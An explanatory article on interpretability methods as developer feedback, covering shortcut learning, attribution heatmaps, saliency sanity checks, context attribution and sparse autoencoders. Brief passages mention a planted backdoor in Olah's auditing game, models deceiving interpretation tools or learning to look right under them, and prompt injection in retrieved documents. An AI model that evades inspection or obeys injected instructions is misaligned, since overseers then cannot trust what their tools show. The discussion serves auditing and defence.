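# How interpretation methods give developers feedback for understanding and improving neural networks

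## What does interpretation tell a developer that a test score does not?

A neural network is a computer program that learns a task from examples instead of following rules that a programmer wrote. Interpretation methods describe what such a network computes in terms a person can understand. *Toward Transparent AI* (Räuker, Ho and colleagues, 2022), a survey of more than 300 works, defines them in roughly this way. Developers (the people who train, test, audit or repair networks) mostly judge a network by its score on a test set, a collection of examples with known answers that they kept out of training. The score measures how often the network is right, but it gives very little information about how the network reaches its answers.

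The image classifiers EfficientNet-b0 and ResNet-50 correctly classify 77.2% and 77.6% of test images on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. Xiao, Engstrom and colleagues (2020), in *Noise or Signal*, tested how much networks like these depend on the background. They cut the objects out of photographs in nine broad classes, such as dogs, birds and vehicles, and pasted them onto backgrounds from other photographs, either of the same class or of a class picked at random. The object stays in the picture either way, so the difference in accuracy measures how much a network depends on the background. ResNet-50 lost 6.0 percentage points when the backgrounds became random, and EfficientNet-b0 lost 11.9. Both networks use the object and the background, but EfficientNet-b0 depends on the background about twice as much. Xiao and colleagues also found that more accurate networks tend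 to cope better with changed backgrounds, so test scores are some guide, but a developer could not have learned of the difference between these two networks from their scores.

A test score may not show which rule a network has learned. In a toy experiment in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (2020), Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues trained a small network to tell stars from moons. In the training images, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. At least three rules solve this task: look at the shape, look at the position, or count the white pixels, because the moons are smaller. Test images from the same source contain the same pattern, so all three rules earn the same score. The network had learned position, and its accuracy fell to chance when the shapes moved. Geirhos and colleagues call such a rule a shortcut. It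 relies on a spurious correlation, a pattern that predicts the right answer in the training data but has no real connection with it. Other examples are a classifier in *Why Should I Trust You?* (2016) that separated wolves from huskies by the snow in the picture, and a fake-news benchmark on which, according to *What Does 99% Accuracy Measure?* (2026), high scores reflect an article's source and topic rather than its truth.

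Networks trained the same way can get nearly the same test score and still perform differently on other data. In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) trained 50 copies of ResNet-50 with the same data and procedure, changing only the random seed, the number that sets the starting values and the order of the examples. All 50 scored about 75.9% on ImageNet, with a standard deviation of 0.1 points. On heavily pixelated versions of the images, the standard deviation was 2.4 points, and a copy's score on the ordinary images was a poor predictor of its score on the pixelated ones. When a training procedure can return many networks that do equally well on ordinary test data, which one the developer gets is partly luck. D'Amour and colleagues call such a procedure underspecified.

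Better tests alone may not be enough for developers. Xiao, Geirhos and D'Amour all exposed the differences with altered test images, without looking inside the models, but somebody has to suspect that the background matters before swapping it. Räuker and colleagues see the distinctive value of interpretation in open-ended search, where a person studying a network can find flaws that no existing test covers. Orgad, Barez and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretability Can Be Actionable*, add that standard evaluations detect failures without explaining their causes, which developers need to understand to fix them. The two approaches work best together, because developers can use interpretation to identify a possible cause and then an altered test to check it.

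### How a network computes and learns

A network consists of layers of units called neurons. Each neuron takes in numbers, multiplies each by a weight, adds up the results and passes the sum through a function, such as one that replaces negative values with zero. With inputs 2 and 3 and weights 0.5 and −0.2, the sum is 0.4, and the neuron passes 0.4 on to the next layer. If the second weight were −0.4, the sum would be −0.2 and the neuron would output zero.

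These outputs are the network's activations. They are computed anew for each input, while the weights stay fixed once training is over. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes how early layers in an image network learn to respond to edges and basic shapes, and deeper layers combine these into patterns such as faces. A feature, which the network learns without a programmer specifying it, is a direction or unit in the activations that stands for something a person can name.

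Training sets the weights. The developer chooses a loss, a number that is high when the network's outputs are wrong and low when they are right. For every weight *w*, an algorithm works out how the loss *L* would change if that weight went up slightly, and then moves the weight a small step in the direction that lowers the loss:

*w* ← *w* − *η* · ∂*L*/∂*w*

This update, with step size *η*, is gradient descent, and training repeats it over many examples. In ordinary training, the loss depends only on the outputs, so a rule based on grass and a rule based on cows have the same loss if they give the same answers on the training photographs. Fine-tuning continues training from the finished weights on a smaller, more specialised set of examples.

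Developers train large language models, the networks behind chatbots, in several stages. They first split text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token across an enormous body of text. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026) gives the objective as maximising the sum of log *P*(*x*ₜ | *x*₁, …, *x*ₜ₋₁), the log-probability of each token given the ones before it. The pretrained model has broad knowledge but no particular tendency to follow instructions. Supervised fine-tuning then trains it on instructions paired with good responses. In reinforcement learning, the model produces its own responses and receives a reward for desirable ones. The reward may reflect human preferences or an automatic check, such as whether code runs correctly.

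*What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to this last stage, explains that reinforcement learning can only reshape attempts the model already makes, because it cannot reward an attempt that never occurs. So when a finished model does something strange, the cause may lie in any of the training stages, and the fix depends on which one. The developer might need to filter the pretraining text, correct the instruction pairs or rewrite the reward. A score on the finished model gives little help in choosing among these fixes.

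### Five kinds of feedback

Feedback here means information from an interpretation method that a developer can use to understand or change a network. It comes in five kinds.

Input attribution scores each part of an input by how much it contributed to the output. For an image, the result is often a map of the most influential pixels. If the map for a "wolf" prediction highlights the snow, the developer can collect photographs of wolves on grass and huskies in snow.

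Interpretation can show a developer what a network represents internally. The developer may train a probe, a simple classifier that reads one property from the activations, or use a sparse autoencoder, a small network that rewrites activations as a combination of a few features from a large learned dictionary. The results can inform the choice of training data. Orgad and colleagues describe work by Newman and colleagues (2025) that started from the finding that a model's internal signals of truthfulness can contradict what it writes. Newman and colleagues trained the model further on those of its own answers that agreed with the internal signals, which reduced the rate of false statements.

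**Descriptions of the internal state in words.** A natural language autoencoder (NLA) is a pair of language models, one that turns an activation into text and one that rebuilds the activation from that text alone. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) applied an NLA to an early version of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 that sometimes answered English messages in Russian. The NLA repeatedly described the user's first language as really being Russian. One of the messages mentioned vodka, so the researchers changed it to champagne, but the model still answered in Russian. The descriptions led them to search the training data, where they found prompts that someone had translated into English paired with responses still in the original language. A developer can use this finding to decide which data to correct.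 NLA descriptions also contain invented claims, so Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) recommends reading them for recurring themes and checking the findings by other means.

Training-data attribution estimates how much each training example contributed to a behaviour, which can help a developer decide which examples to drop. Orgad and colleagues report that Agia and colleagues (2025) identified the demonstrations that were making a robot worse and achieved state-of-the-art results with only 33% of the original data.

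Model diffing compares the insides of two versions of a model to find what training changed. Suppose a company fine-tunes its model on customer-service conversations and the test scores barely move. Model diffing could still reveal a new tendency, and the company could hold back the update while it searches the fine-tuning data for the cause. *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) found that a natural language autoencoder (NLA) built for an original model also works on lightly fine-tuned versions of it, with little loss in how well it reconstructs their activations, so developers may not need to train a new NLA for each version.

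### From observation to repair

A developer still has to turn this feedback into a repair. After observing something odd, the developer forms a hypothesis about its cause and tests it. If the test goes against the hypothesis, the developer forms another. Otherwise, the developer changes the data, the training procedure, the network's design or the weights themselves, and then checks again.

In their background study, Xiao and colleagues formed a hypothesis, tested it, and then changed the training data. They first trained networks on images with the object removed. These networks still classified about 40 to 50% of ordinary test images correctly, compared with 11% for guessing. Backgrounds alone could therefore help predict the class, which suggested that normally trained networks were using them too. Tests with swapped backgrounds confirmed this. Xiao and colleagues then trained a new network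 on images with random backgrounds, which were useless for predicting the class.

The new network was 17.3 points more accurate than one with ordinary training on images with random backgrounds, and 22.3 points more accurate on images whose background always came from a wrong class. Given only a background, its accuracy was about 15%, barely better than guessing. Input attribution also showed that the influential pixels now lay more on the object, though Xiao and colleagues show this for only two images.

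The repaired network did worse on the original, unaltered photographs, where backgrounds do help. A developer with only the ordinary test score would have seen a drop and discarded the repair. That would be reasonable if the network will only be used on photographs like those in the test set, where the background is a good clue, but it could be a mistake if the network will be used elsewhere. The developer can make that choice deliberately only after learning that the network relies on backgrounds.

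### Olah's case for looking inside

Evan Hubinger's blog post *Chris Olah's views on AGI safety* (2019) gives reasons for developers to want this kind of feedback. The post was early and influential in AI safety, the research field concerned with preventing AI systems from causing harm. AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, AI with abilities as broad as a person's. Olah led the interpretability team at OpenAI at the time. Hubinger warned that the post was his own interpretation of Olah's beliefs, but Olah called it "a pretty accurate description" in the comments and credited many of the ideas to colleagues.

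Olah put auditing first, meaning that developers would examine what a system had learned before releasing it. If they found a dangerous substitute for the intended goal, they could discard the system and try again. His team measured its progress with a game. One researcher secretly alters a network, for example so that it labels any picture containing both a dog and a cat as a rifle. A second researcher then tries to identify the change using only interpretation tools, without seeing the network's errors. According to Hubinger, the argument for auditing holds as long as the system is not actively trying to deceive the tools.

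Developers who understood why a network worked could also design the next one deliberately and foresee more of its failures, whereas they had mostly improved networks by trying many techniques and keeping whatever raised the benchmark score. Olah also expected attitudes to change. People who have only seen bridges made by piling up wood may not know what to worry about in a bigger bridge, but people who have seen a structural analysis will notice when one is missing.

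In the third benefit, feedback on process, the network rather than the developer receives the feedback, through the loss or the reward. Developers would reward a model for reaching its answer in an acceptable way as well as for the answer itself. Olah and his co-authors had warned in an earlier article that this kind of training may produce a model that only looks right when examined with the interpretation tool. A developer who uses an interpretation method to train a model can therefore no longer fully trust what that method shows.

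Hubinger's post also discusses the worry that better understanding would speed up AI development in general. Olah agreed that it probably would, but bet that the benefits were larger. Daniel Filan, reviewing the post later, thought the strongest argument against the programme was that people might not be able to understand powerful systems at all. By then, Olah's team had published detailed accounts of an image network's internals, but they had inspected its weights and neurons by hand, and Filan did not expect that to scale.

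### When a finding is actionable

Olah's argument was mostly about what interpretation might one day make possible. By 2026 the field was large, and Orgad and colleagues complained that much of its work had changed nothing outside the field. They call interpretability work actionable if its insights about a model guide actions toward a goal other than interpretability, such as better performance or safety. They define an action as a decision that people would not have made without the insight, so an explanation that only supports what the developer already planned to do does not qualify.

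They grade work on two dimensions, concreteness and validation. Concreteness is how precisely the work specifies an action to take. A remark that a result "could inform safety research" ranks lowest, and exact instructions with implementation details rank highest. Validation is how much evidence there is that the action helps.

One line of research moved from low to high on both concreteness and validation. Geva and colleagues (2021) proposed that certain layers in a language model work like a memory, where particular patterns in the text retrieve particular stored information. They recommended no specific action, so Orgad and colleagues rate the paper low on both scales, though they value it as a starting point. Meng and colleagues (2022) built on the idea with a method for editing facts stored in a language model by changing its weights, without retraining the whole model. This work rates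 high on concreteness because a developer can carry out the procedure, and high on validation because the researchers did so themselves and measured the results.

Some researchers, including David Bau, defend curiosity-driven work by arguing that nobody can predict which techniques will turn out to be useful. Orgad and colleagues do not dispute this, and they do not expect every paper to fix a model. But they want papers that claim practical value to compare their methods with simpler options available to developers, such as rewording the prompt or fine-tuning the model. On AxBench, a benchmark for methods of steering a language model's behaviour, prompting and fine-tuning often did better than methods that work on the model's internal features.

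## Which parts of an input does the model rely on?

A developer who suspects that a classifier relies on snow, or that a chatbot ignored a paragraph of its instructions, can start with input attribution, which scores each part of the input by its estimated effect on the output. For images, developers usually colour the pixels by their scores to make a heatmap, or saliency map. Some methods compute the scores from gradients, while others remove parts of the input and run the network again.

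### Gradients and integrated gradients

Attribution uses gradients with respect to the input, rather than the weights as in training. If *F* is the network's score for "horse", the plain gradient ∂*F*/∂*x*ᵢ measures how fast the score would rise if pixel *i* became slightly brighter. One backward pass through the network gives this number for every pixel, so the method takes little compute.

But the gradient describes only very small changes, and a network's output often levels off once there is enough evidence. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, show that the gradient can then miss the input that mattered most. Take a function with two inputs:

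*F*(*x*₁, *x*₂) = min(*x*₁, 1) + 0.1·*x*₂

Suppose *x*₁ measures how horse-shaped the object is and *x*₂ measures how green the background is. The score rises with *x*₁ only until *x*₁ reaches 1. At the input (2, 1), the score is 1 + 0.1 = 1.1, and nearly all of it comes from the shape. The gradient is 0 for *x*₁, because a slightly more horse-like shape would not change the score, and 0.1 for *x*₂. A developer reading the gradients would conclude that the network relies only on the background.

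Integrated gradients, the method that Sundararajan and colleagues propose, starts from a baseline *x*′ that stands for the absence of information, such as a black image. It moves in a straight line from the baseline to the real input and averages the gradient along the way:

IGᵢ(*x*) = (*x*ᵢ − *x*′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂*F*(*x*′ + *α*(*x* − *x*′))/∂*x*ᵢ d*α*

With the baseline (0, 0), the path in the example is (2*α*, *α*). The gradient for *x*₁ is 1 over the first half of the path and 0 over the second half, so it averages 0.5. Multiplying this average by the distance of 2 gives *x*₁ an attribution of 1. The gradient for *x*₂ is 0.1 along the whole path and the distance is 1, so *x*₂ gets an attribution of 0.1.

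The two attributions add up to 1.1, the difference between the score at the input and the score at the baseline. This always holds for integrated gradients, a property Sundararajan and colleagues call completeness. In practice, developers approximate the integral by computing gradients at 20 to 300 points along the path. They can check whether they used enough points by comparing the sum of the attributions with the difference in scores.

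The choice of baseline affects the result. Because the formula multiplies by *x*ᵢ − *x*′ᵢ, a black pixel always gets a score of zero against a black baseline, even if the network recognises a black horse by its colour. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn (2023), in *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method*, note that others had found counterexamples to the original mathematical claims that the method is unique, and they give four sets of conditions that only this method satisfies.

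### Removing parts of the input

*Why Should I Trust You?* introduced LIME, an attribution method that needs no gradients. LIME divides an image into segments, makes many copies with random segments blanked out, and runs the classifier on each copy. It then fits a linear model that predicts the classifier's output from which segments are present, giving more weight to copies that resemble the original. Each segment's coefficient is its attribution. The linear model approximates the classifier only for inputs close to this image.

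Since the copies are random, a second run can give a different explanation. Fixing the random seed makes the results repeatable, but *LIMEtree* (2020) describes this as only an illusion of stability. Blanking a segment may also fail to remove what was in it. If LIME fills the snowy segments of the husky photograph with their average colour, the result is an off-white mosaic that still looks like snow.

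SHAP uses the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a shared cost or payoff. Starting from the baseline, it switches the parts of the input on one at a time and credits each part with the resulting change in output. A part's Shapley value is its average credit over all possible orders.

Sundararajan and colleagues compare the Shapley value and integrated gradients on *F* = min(*x*₁, *x*₂), with a baseline of (0, 0) and an input of (1, 3). If *x*₁ changes from its baseline value first, the output stays at min(1, 0) = 0 and rises to 1 only when *x*₂ changes, so *x*₂ gets all the credit. In the other order, *x*₁ gets it. The Shapley value averages the two orders and gives each input ½. Integrated gradients gives *x*₁ all the credit because *x*₁ is the smaller number all along the straight line from baseline to input and so determines the minimum. Deleting either input on its own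 takes the output from 1 to 0, so under that method both inputs score 1 and the scores add up to twice the output. None of these results is a mistake, and Sundararajan and colleagues call the choice between the first two methods somewhat subjective.

Exact Shapley values are impractical for large inputs because there are too many orders to run. An image of 100 by 100 pixels has 10,000 parts, and even one order takes 10,000 runs of the network, so SHAP approximates the average. Many of the images with only some pixels switched on don't resemble anything in the training data, so the network's response to them may be a poor guide to how it handles real photographs.

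### The horse classifier and the copyright tag

*Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues, 2019) compared a neural network with a Fisher vector classifier, an older kind of image classifier, on PASCAL VOC 2007, a benchmark of 9,963 photographs. The two did almost equally well on horses, with average precision of 81.6% for the neural network and 80.5% for the Fisher vector classifier.

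The heatmaps came from layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which starts with the output score and passes it back through the model, dividing it at each step in proportion to what each input contributed. If a neuron has a relevance of 0.8 and its two inputs contributed 3 and 1 to its sum, they receive 0.6 and 0.2. Sundararajan and colleagues object that two networks that compute exactly the same function can get different LRP scores, but the difference between these two heatmaps was hard to miss. The neural network's heatmap lay on the horse and rider, while the Fisher vector classifier's lay on a copyright tag in the bottom left corner of the picture. About 20% of the horse photographs had such a tag, and no one had noticed in almost a decade of using the benchmark.

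Lapuschkin and colleagues confirmed the finding by editing the pictures. When they removed the tag from a horse photograph, the Fisher vector classifier no longer labelled it a horse, while the neural network's output hardly changed. When they pasted the tag onto a picture of a sports car in a meadow, the Fisher vector classifier labelled it a horse. They named this kind of behaviour after Clever Hans, a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was watching its trainer's reactions.

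A person had found the tag by looking at individual heatmaps, which is slow and can miss things. Lapuschkin and colleagues therefore developed spectral relevance analysis (SpRAy). It computes a heatmap for every image in a class, shrinks the heatmaps to the same size and groups similar ones with a clustering algorithm. A person then inspects a few groups instead of thousands of heatmaps. SpRAy found four groups among the Fisher vector classifier's heatmaps for horse images: a horse with a rider, hurdles and other riding equipment, the tag in upright pictures, and the tag in wide pictures.

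SpRAy also found a shortcut that people had missed when they went through heatmaps for all 20 classes. The network needed square images, so the researchers had padded the photographs by repeating the pixels at the border. The padding around aeroplanes was mostly plain blue sky, which the network used to recognise them. Changing the padding strongly affected the network's output. This example shows the value of clustering better than the horse tag does, because nobody knew about the padding shortcut beforehand. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) applied SpRAy to a digit classifier with a colour shortcut and found two distinct clusters, one for colour and one for shape.

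Heatmaps can also help a developer follow training. Lapuschkin and colleagues trained a network six times to play the video game Breakout and measured how much relevance the heatmaps assigned to each object. The ball gained relevance first and the paddle soon after. After roughly 50 of the 200 training epochs, relevance shifted to the edges of the wall, where good players dig a tunnel. In a smaller network, the tunnel never became important, and play stayed below human level. Plain gradient maps gave the tunnel no weight, so a developer using them would have missed the change in strategy.

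### Hospital markers in chest X-rays

Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, several groups reported networks that detected the disease in chest X-rays with high accuracy. In *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020) trained networks the same way. Their main dataset had 408 positive X-rays, gathered from publications and websites, and 112,120 negative ones from a single American hospital, so any visible difference between the sources perfectly predicted the diagnosis. The networks lost half of their predictive performance on X-rays from other hospitals.

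To find out why, DeGrave and colleagues used expected gradients, a version of integrated gradients that averages over many baselines. Their baselines were X-rays of patients without COVID-19. Some heatmaps highlighted the lungs. Many also highlighted the laterality markers, which technicians add to show the patient's left or right side. The style of these markers differed between the sources.

DeGrave and colleagues then swapped the markers between a positive and a negative X-ray. The model's predicted log-odds of COVID-19 fell by 5.63 for the positive image and rose by 13.85 for the negative one. That rise multiplies the predicted odds by about a million. Swapping random patches of the same size, up to 1,000 times, almost never had as large an effect. This is only one pair of images, but the random swaps make it unlikely that the editing itself caused the change.

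Testing at another hospital would not have caught everything, because differences in how patients were positioned carried over between the datasets, and a network could use them and still do well on outside data. *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia* (Zech, Badgeley and colleagues, 2018) had described a related problem. Its pneumonia network scored an AUC of 0.931 on new X-rays from the two hospital systems that supplied its training data, but 0.815 at a third. (AUC is the chance that the network ranks a random sick patient above a random healthy one.) Pneumonia was far more common in one of the two training systems, at 34.2% against 1.2%, so ranking patients by hospital alone gave an AUC of 0.861.

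Zech and colleagues trained a separate network to identify which hospital system an X-ray came from. It was right for 99.95% of the X-rays from one system, and its heatmaps highlighted a metal marker in the corner. Cropping out the marker would still leave other clues. When Zech and colleagues divided each image into 49 regions, an average of about 36 were each enough on their own to identify the hospital system with at least 95% certainty.

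### Do heatmaps depend on what the network learned?

A heatmap that traces the outline of a bird in a photograph looks like a sensible explanation, but it may contain no information about the network. An edge detector, a simple program that traces outlines, can produce a similar image from the photograph alone. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) devised two tests of whether heatmaps depend on what the network has learned. In one, they replaced a trained network's weights with random numbers, layer by layer from the output to the input, and checked whether the heatmap changed. In the other, they trained a network on shuffled labels until it had memorised them, and compared its heatmaps with those of a network trained on the correct labels.

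Plain gradients and Grad-CAM, which makes a coarse map from the network's last convolutional layer, passed the test. Guided backpropagation, which gives cleaner pictures by setting negative values to zero as it passes the gradient back, failed because its pictures hardly changed even when every weight was random. Integrated gradients gave a mixed result. The bird remained visible after several blocks of layers had been randomized, partly because the formula multiplies the gradient by the input, but the pattern of positive and negative scores broke down almost immediately.

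Sundararajan and Taly, two of the inventors of integrated gradients, argued in *A Note about* (2018) that an earlier workshop version of the study had made their method look insensitive to the weights by ignoring the signs of the scores. Adebayo and colleagues then reported results both with and without signs, and integrated gradients does respond to the weights when signs are included. But a developer who looks at a heatmap of absolute values will still see the bird.

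In *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Yona and Greenfeld (2021) attributed the similar heatmaps from trained and random networks to the choice of task. If a picture contains only one object, both networks may respond to it, so similar heatmaps are not evidence against the method. They built pictures with two objects, such as an espresso beside a baboon, where only one determined the label. With guided backpropagation, the trained network's heatmap covered the relevant object, while the random network's covered both. The method's heatmaps can therefore depend on the network's weights. Yona and Greenfeld concluded that the test is too weak to choose between methods, not that guided backpropagation is a good one.

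In *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022) proved that a heatmap of pure noise gets an excellent score on these checks, because two samples of noise don't resemble each other. They also showed that randomising only the upper layers leaves much of the network's behaviour intact. If the lower layers do not respond to the surface of a lake, the upper layers can't either, so a faithful heatmap should leave the lake blank both before and after randomisation. When they blurred parts of the image and measured the effect on the output, guided backpropagation and several forms of LRP did substantially better than plain or integrated gradients. Five of the six authors had a stake in the question, because they had worked on the horse study, which relied on LRP.

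The argument about lower layers does not apply to a heatmap that stays the same when the whole network is random. The best defence in that case is Yona and Greenfeld's, which depends on the images used. It seems reasonable to treat a failed test as a warning about using the method on that kind of image, and a pass as very weak evidence in the method's favour. The choice of method can also change what a developer finds. In *Multi-centre benchmarking of deep learning models for COVID-19 detection in chest x-rays*, Grad-CAM consistently highlighted medically relevant regions, while more detailed gradient maps also picked out monitor wires, tubes and annotations.

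### Long prompts

A language model's input may be a long prompt with instructions and retrieved documents, and its output is a whole response. Researchers usually hold the response fixed and measure how its log-probability changes when they remove part of the prompt. This is called context attribution. *TracLLM* (2025) and *AttnTrace* (2025) apply it to contexts with many passages. *AttnTrace* focuses on prompt injection, where someone hides a malicious instruction in a document, and on false information planted in the sources. A developer whose assistant has misbehaved could use such a method to look for the responsible passage.

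Measuring each token's effect by deleting it takes one run per token. *Sketching Language Models for Context Attribution* (Liaw, Mehta et al., 2026) estimates all the effects with a number of runs that does not grow with the length of the prompt. The method gradually fades many tokens at once, in random proportions, and measures how the output changes. Backpropagation turns each measurement into information about every token. The algorithm then deletes, one at a time, the few tokens whose estimates are least certain.

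For an error of size *ε*, the number of runs is proportional to √(log(1/*ε*))/*ε*. With *ε* = 0.01, that is about 215 times a constant, whether the prompt has ten thousand tokens or a million, although each run takes more computation than an ordinary one. The guarantee requires stability, which means roughly that the terms describing how deletions combine must shrink quickly. Liaw and colleagues found a pattern consistent with this in Llama-3.2-1B, a small model, and tested the algorithm on it with a small retrieval task. They also proved that no algorithm with the same kind of access can do much better.

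Attribution can also work on whole paragraphs. *Turn-Averaged SAEs for Feature Discovery and Long-Context Attribution* (2026) used sparse autoencoder features to connect a response to paragraphs of a system prompt, the standing instructions a developer gives a model. The prompt had 12 paragraphs, and each of 8 questions called for one of them. For every question, the relevant paragraph received a larger share of the attribution than it did for a neutral question. This is encouraging, but the prompt was artificial and each paragraph contained a distinct instruction, whereas real instructions overlap.

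Much of the other evidence also comes from small models. *Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models* (2026) tested 7 prompts on 8 models, most with fewer than 2 billion parameters. *Fine-grained Analysis of Brain-LLM Alignment through Input Attribution* (2025) found that next-word prediction on 640-word inputs relied on a narrow set of recent words, and that this set stayed much the same when the inputs were cut to 80 words. So most of a long prompt may matter little for predicting many individual words.

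A passage can get a low score even if the model used it. If two documents contain the same fact, deleting either one may change nothing, because the other is still there. The same can happen if the model knows the fact from training. *How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows* (2026) describes two common checks on the scores. One removes the highest-scoring passages together and measures how far the response's probability falls. The other tests whether the scores predict the effects of removing different combinations of passages.

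### What a heatmap leaves out

A heatmap shows which pixels influenced a prediction, but not what feature the network detected in them. The husky classifier in *Why Should I Trust You?* predicted "wolf" when there was snow or simply a light background at the bottom of the picture. A heatmap that highlights the snow doesn't show which of the two the network detected. Similarly, an X-ray network whose heatmap lies entirely on the lungs could still be using a shortcut, such as recognizing the hospital, since Zech and colleagues found traces of the hospital in most regions of the image. A single score per pixel also cannot show how the network combines pixels, for example by taking the minimum of two values.

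DeGrave and colleagues found that their heatmaps highlighted the patients' shoulders, which radiologists do not use to diagnose COVID-19. The shoulders tended to sit at the upper edge of the positive X-rays and slightly lower in the negative ones, so the researchers moved the shoulders in a negative X-ray to the top corners. The log-odds of COVID-19 rose by 6.57, significantly more than when they moved random patches there. This suggested that the network was responding to the position of the shoulders rather than to anything in the bones.

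## What do the network's internal units and features represent?

A developer can find out what a network detected in the pixels that a heatmap highlights by working out what each unit inside the network responds to.

### Reading a single neuron

The simplest way to find out what a neuron represents is to run many inputs through the network and sort them by how strongly they activate that neuron. In InceptionV1, an image classifier that Google built in 2014, the top pictures for neuron 4e:55 include cat faces and the fronts of cars. *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) made this neuron a famous example of a unit that responds to unrelated things.

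A list of the examples that activate a neuron most strongly leaves out everything that activates it weakly or moderately. *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* (2024) instead uses images from ten evenly spaced intervals between zero and the highest activation.

Feature visualisation creates an image instead of searching for one. The developer starts with random noise, works out how the neuron's activation *a* would change if each pixel *x* became slightly brighter, and moves every pixel a small step in the direction that raises the activation:

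*x* ← *x* + *η* · ∂*a*/∂*x*

Adjusting an image to increase a neuron's activation is similar to the training update, except that the image changes while the weights stay fixed. Photographs of huskies often contain snow, so such a photograph cannot show which of the two activates the neuron. An image optimized for the neuron should contain mostly what the neuron responds to.

OpenAI's *Introducing Activation Atlases* extends feature visualization from single neurons to combinations of neurons that are active together. One atlas showed how a classifier distinguishes frying pans from woks. Some of the differences were sensible, such as woks being rounder and deeper, but the classifier also treated noodles as evidence of a wok. The researchers confirmed this spurious correlation by adding noodles to the corner of images, which fooled the classifier 45% of the time.

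Language models have too many neurons for people to inspect one by one, so developers use a second language model to label them. It reads the texts that most activate a neuron and writes a short description. To score the description, a model uses only that description to predict which other texts will activate the neuron.

*Sparse Transformer* (2026) applied this to a language model designed to have only a few neurons active at once. For each of 100 neurons, the labelling model classified 20 new texts, 10 that activated the neuron and 10 that did not. The average score was 0.866, compared with 0.5 for guessing, and was 43% higher than for an ordinary network with the same loss. One neuron responded to loud noises and bangs, and another to the moral at the end of a story.

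### Why neurons seemed to mix unrelated things

An automatic labelling project that Nick Cammarata started at OpenAI in 2023 could interpret only 1.7% of the 307,200 neurons in GPT-2 XL, an early language model, according to Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all*. The project scored each label by how well it predicted the neuron's activations. By contrast, *Anthropic's SoLU (Softmax Linear Unit)* describes a study in which people could quickly form a clear hypothesis about 35% of the neurons in a language model, and about 60% after a change to the network's design.

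Like the cat-and-car neuron, many of the remaining neurons seemed to respond to several unrelated things. Researchers call such neurons polysemantic, and they could have several causes.

Linear algebra gives one reason why a single neuron can take part in several concepts. Suppose a layer stores three concepts in three neurons, one in each. *Encoding and Propagation of Grammatical Number in Large Language Models* (2026) points out that the layer could equally store them as patterns across all three neurons, such as (0.5, −3, 2), (1.5, 7, 4) and (6, −2.5, 1). If the next layer's weights change to match, every output stays the same, even though each neuron now takes part in all three concepts. The two arrangements are no longer interchangeable where the network applies a function to each neuron separately, such as replacing negative values with zero. Such functions make a network more likely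 to keep a concept in one neuron, but don't guarantee it.

The explanation that most of the field adopted is superposition, the hypothesis that a network represents more features than it has neurons. Take a layer with two activations and three features, each with its own direction:

French text (1, 0), computer code (−0.6, 0.8), legal language (−0.6, −0.8)

The first activation is −0.6 for both code and legal language, so a developer who studies that neuron alone will find two unrelated meanings. The network can still distinguish them by using both activations. But if a text contains both French and code, their directions add up to (0.4, 0.8), and each feature shows up at a strength of only 0.4 instead of 1. Superposition therefore works best for features that rarely occur together.

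### Sparse autoencoders

If a network does store features in this way, a developer can try to recover their directions with a sparse autoencoder (SAE). An SAE has an encoder, which turns an activation *x* into a list of feature strengths *f*, and a decoder, which rebuilds the activation from that list:

*f* = ReLU(*W*ₑ(*x* − *b*) + *c*)

*x̂* = *W*𝒹 *f* + *b*

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, and *b* and *c* are offsets that the SAE learns. Each column of the decoder matrix *W*𝒹 is the direction of one feature, usually with its length fixed at 1. The list *f* is much longer than *x*, but nearly all of its entries should be zero. Training minimises this loss over many activations:

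*L* = ‖*x* − *x̂*‖² + *λ* Σᵢ *f*ᵢ

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second is a penalty on the total strength of the features, weighted by *λ*, which the developer sets.

Suppose an SAE has learned the three directions above, with the same directions in its encoder and offsets of zero. It receives the activation (−1.2, 1.6). The encoder takes the dot product of this activation with each direction, which gives −1.2 for French, 2 for code and −0.56 for legal language. ReLU turns these into (0, 2, 0). The decoder multiplies the code direction by 2, which reconstructs (−1.2, 1.6) exactly. The reconstruction error is therefore 0, and with *λ* = 0.1 the loss is 0 + 0.1 × 2 = 0.2.

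The same activation is also the sum of French at strength 1.2, code at 3 and legal language at 1. That reconstruction is just as exact, but the strengths add up to 5.2 and the loss is 0.52. The penalty therefore favors the explanation with one feature. It also distorts the result a little, because setting the strength of code to 1.95 instead of 2 would lower the loss from 0.2 to 0.1975. Some newer SAEs avoid this distortion by dropping the penalty and keeping only a fixed number of the strongest features.

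Developers don't specify which features an SAE should learn. After training, they label each feature as they would a neuron, by looking at the texts that activate it. Because one SAE can have millions of features, *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* provides an open-source pipeline that automates this labeling.

The website Neuronpedia publishes the results for many open models. One of its SAEs reads activations from layer 32 of Qwen3-32B, a language model with 32 billion parameters, and has about 65,000 features. Neuronpedia searches 16,384 passages of 128 tokens for the texts that activate each feature. The automatic label for feature 9058 is "James Haley or names like James+last name". The labelling model presumably took the name James Haley from one of the passages that activate the feature most, and generalised from it.

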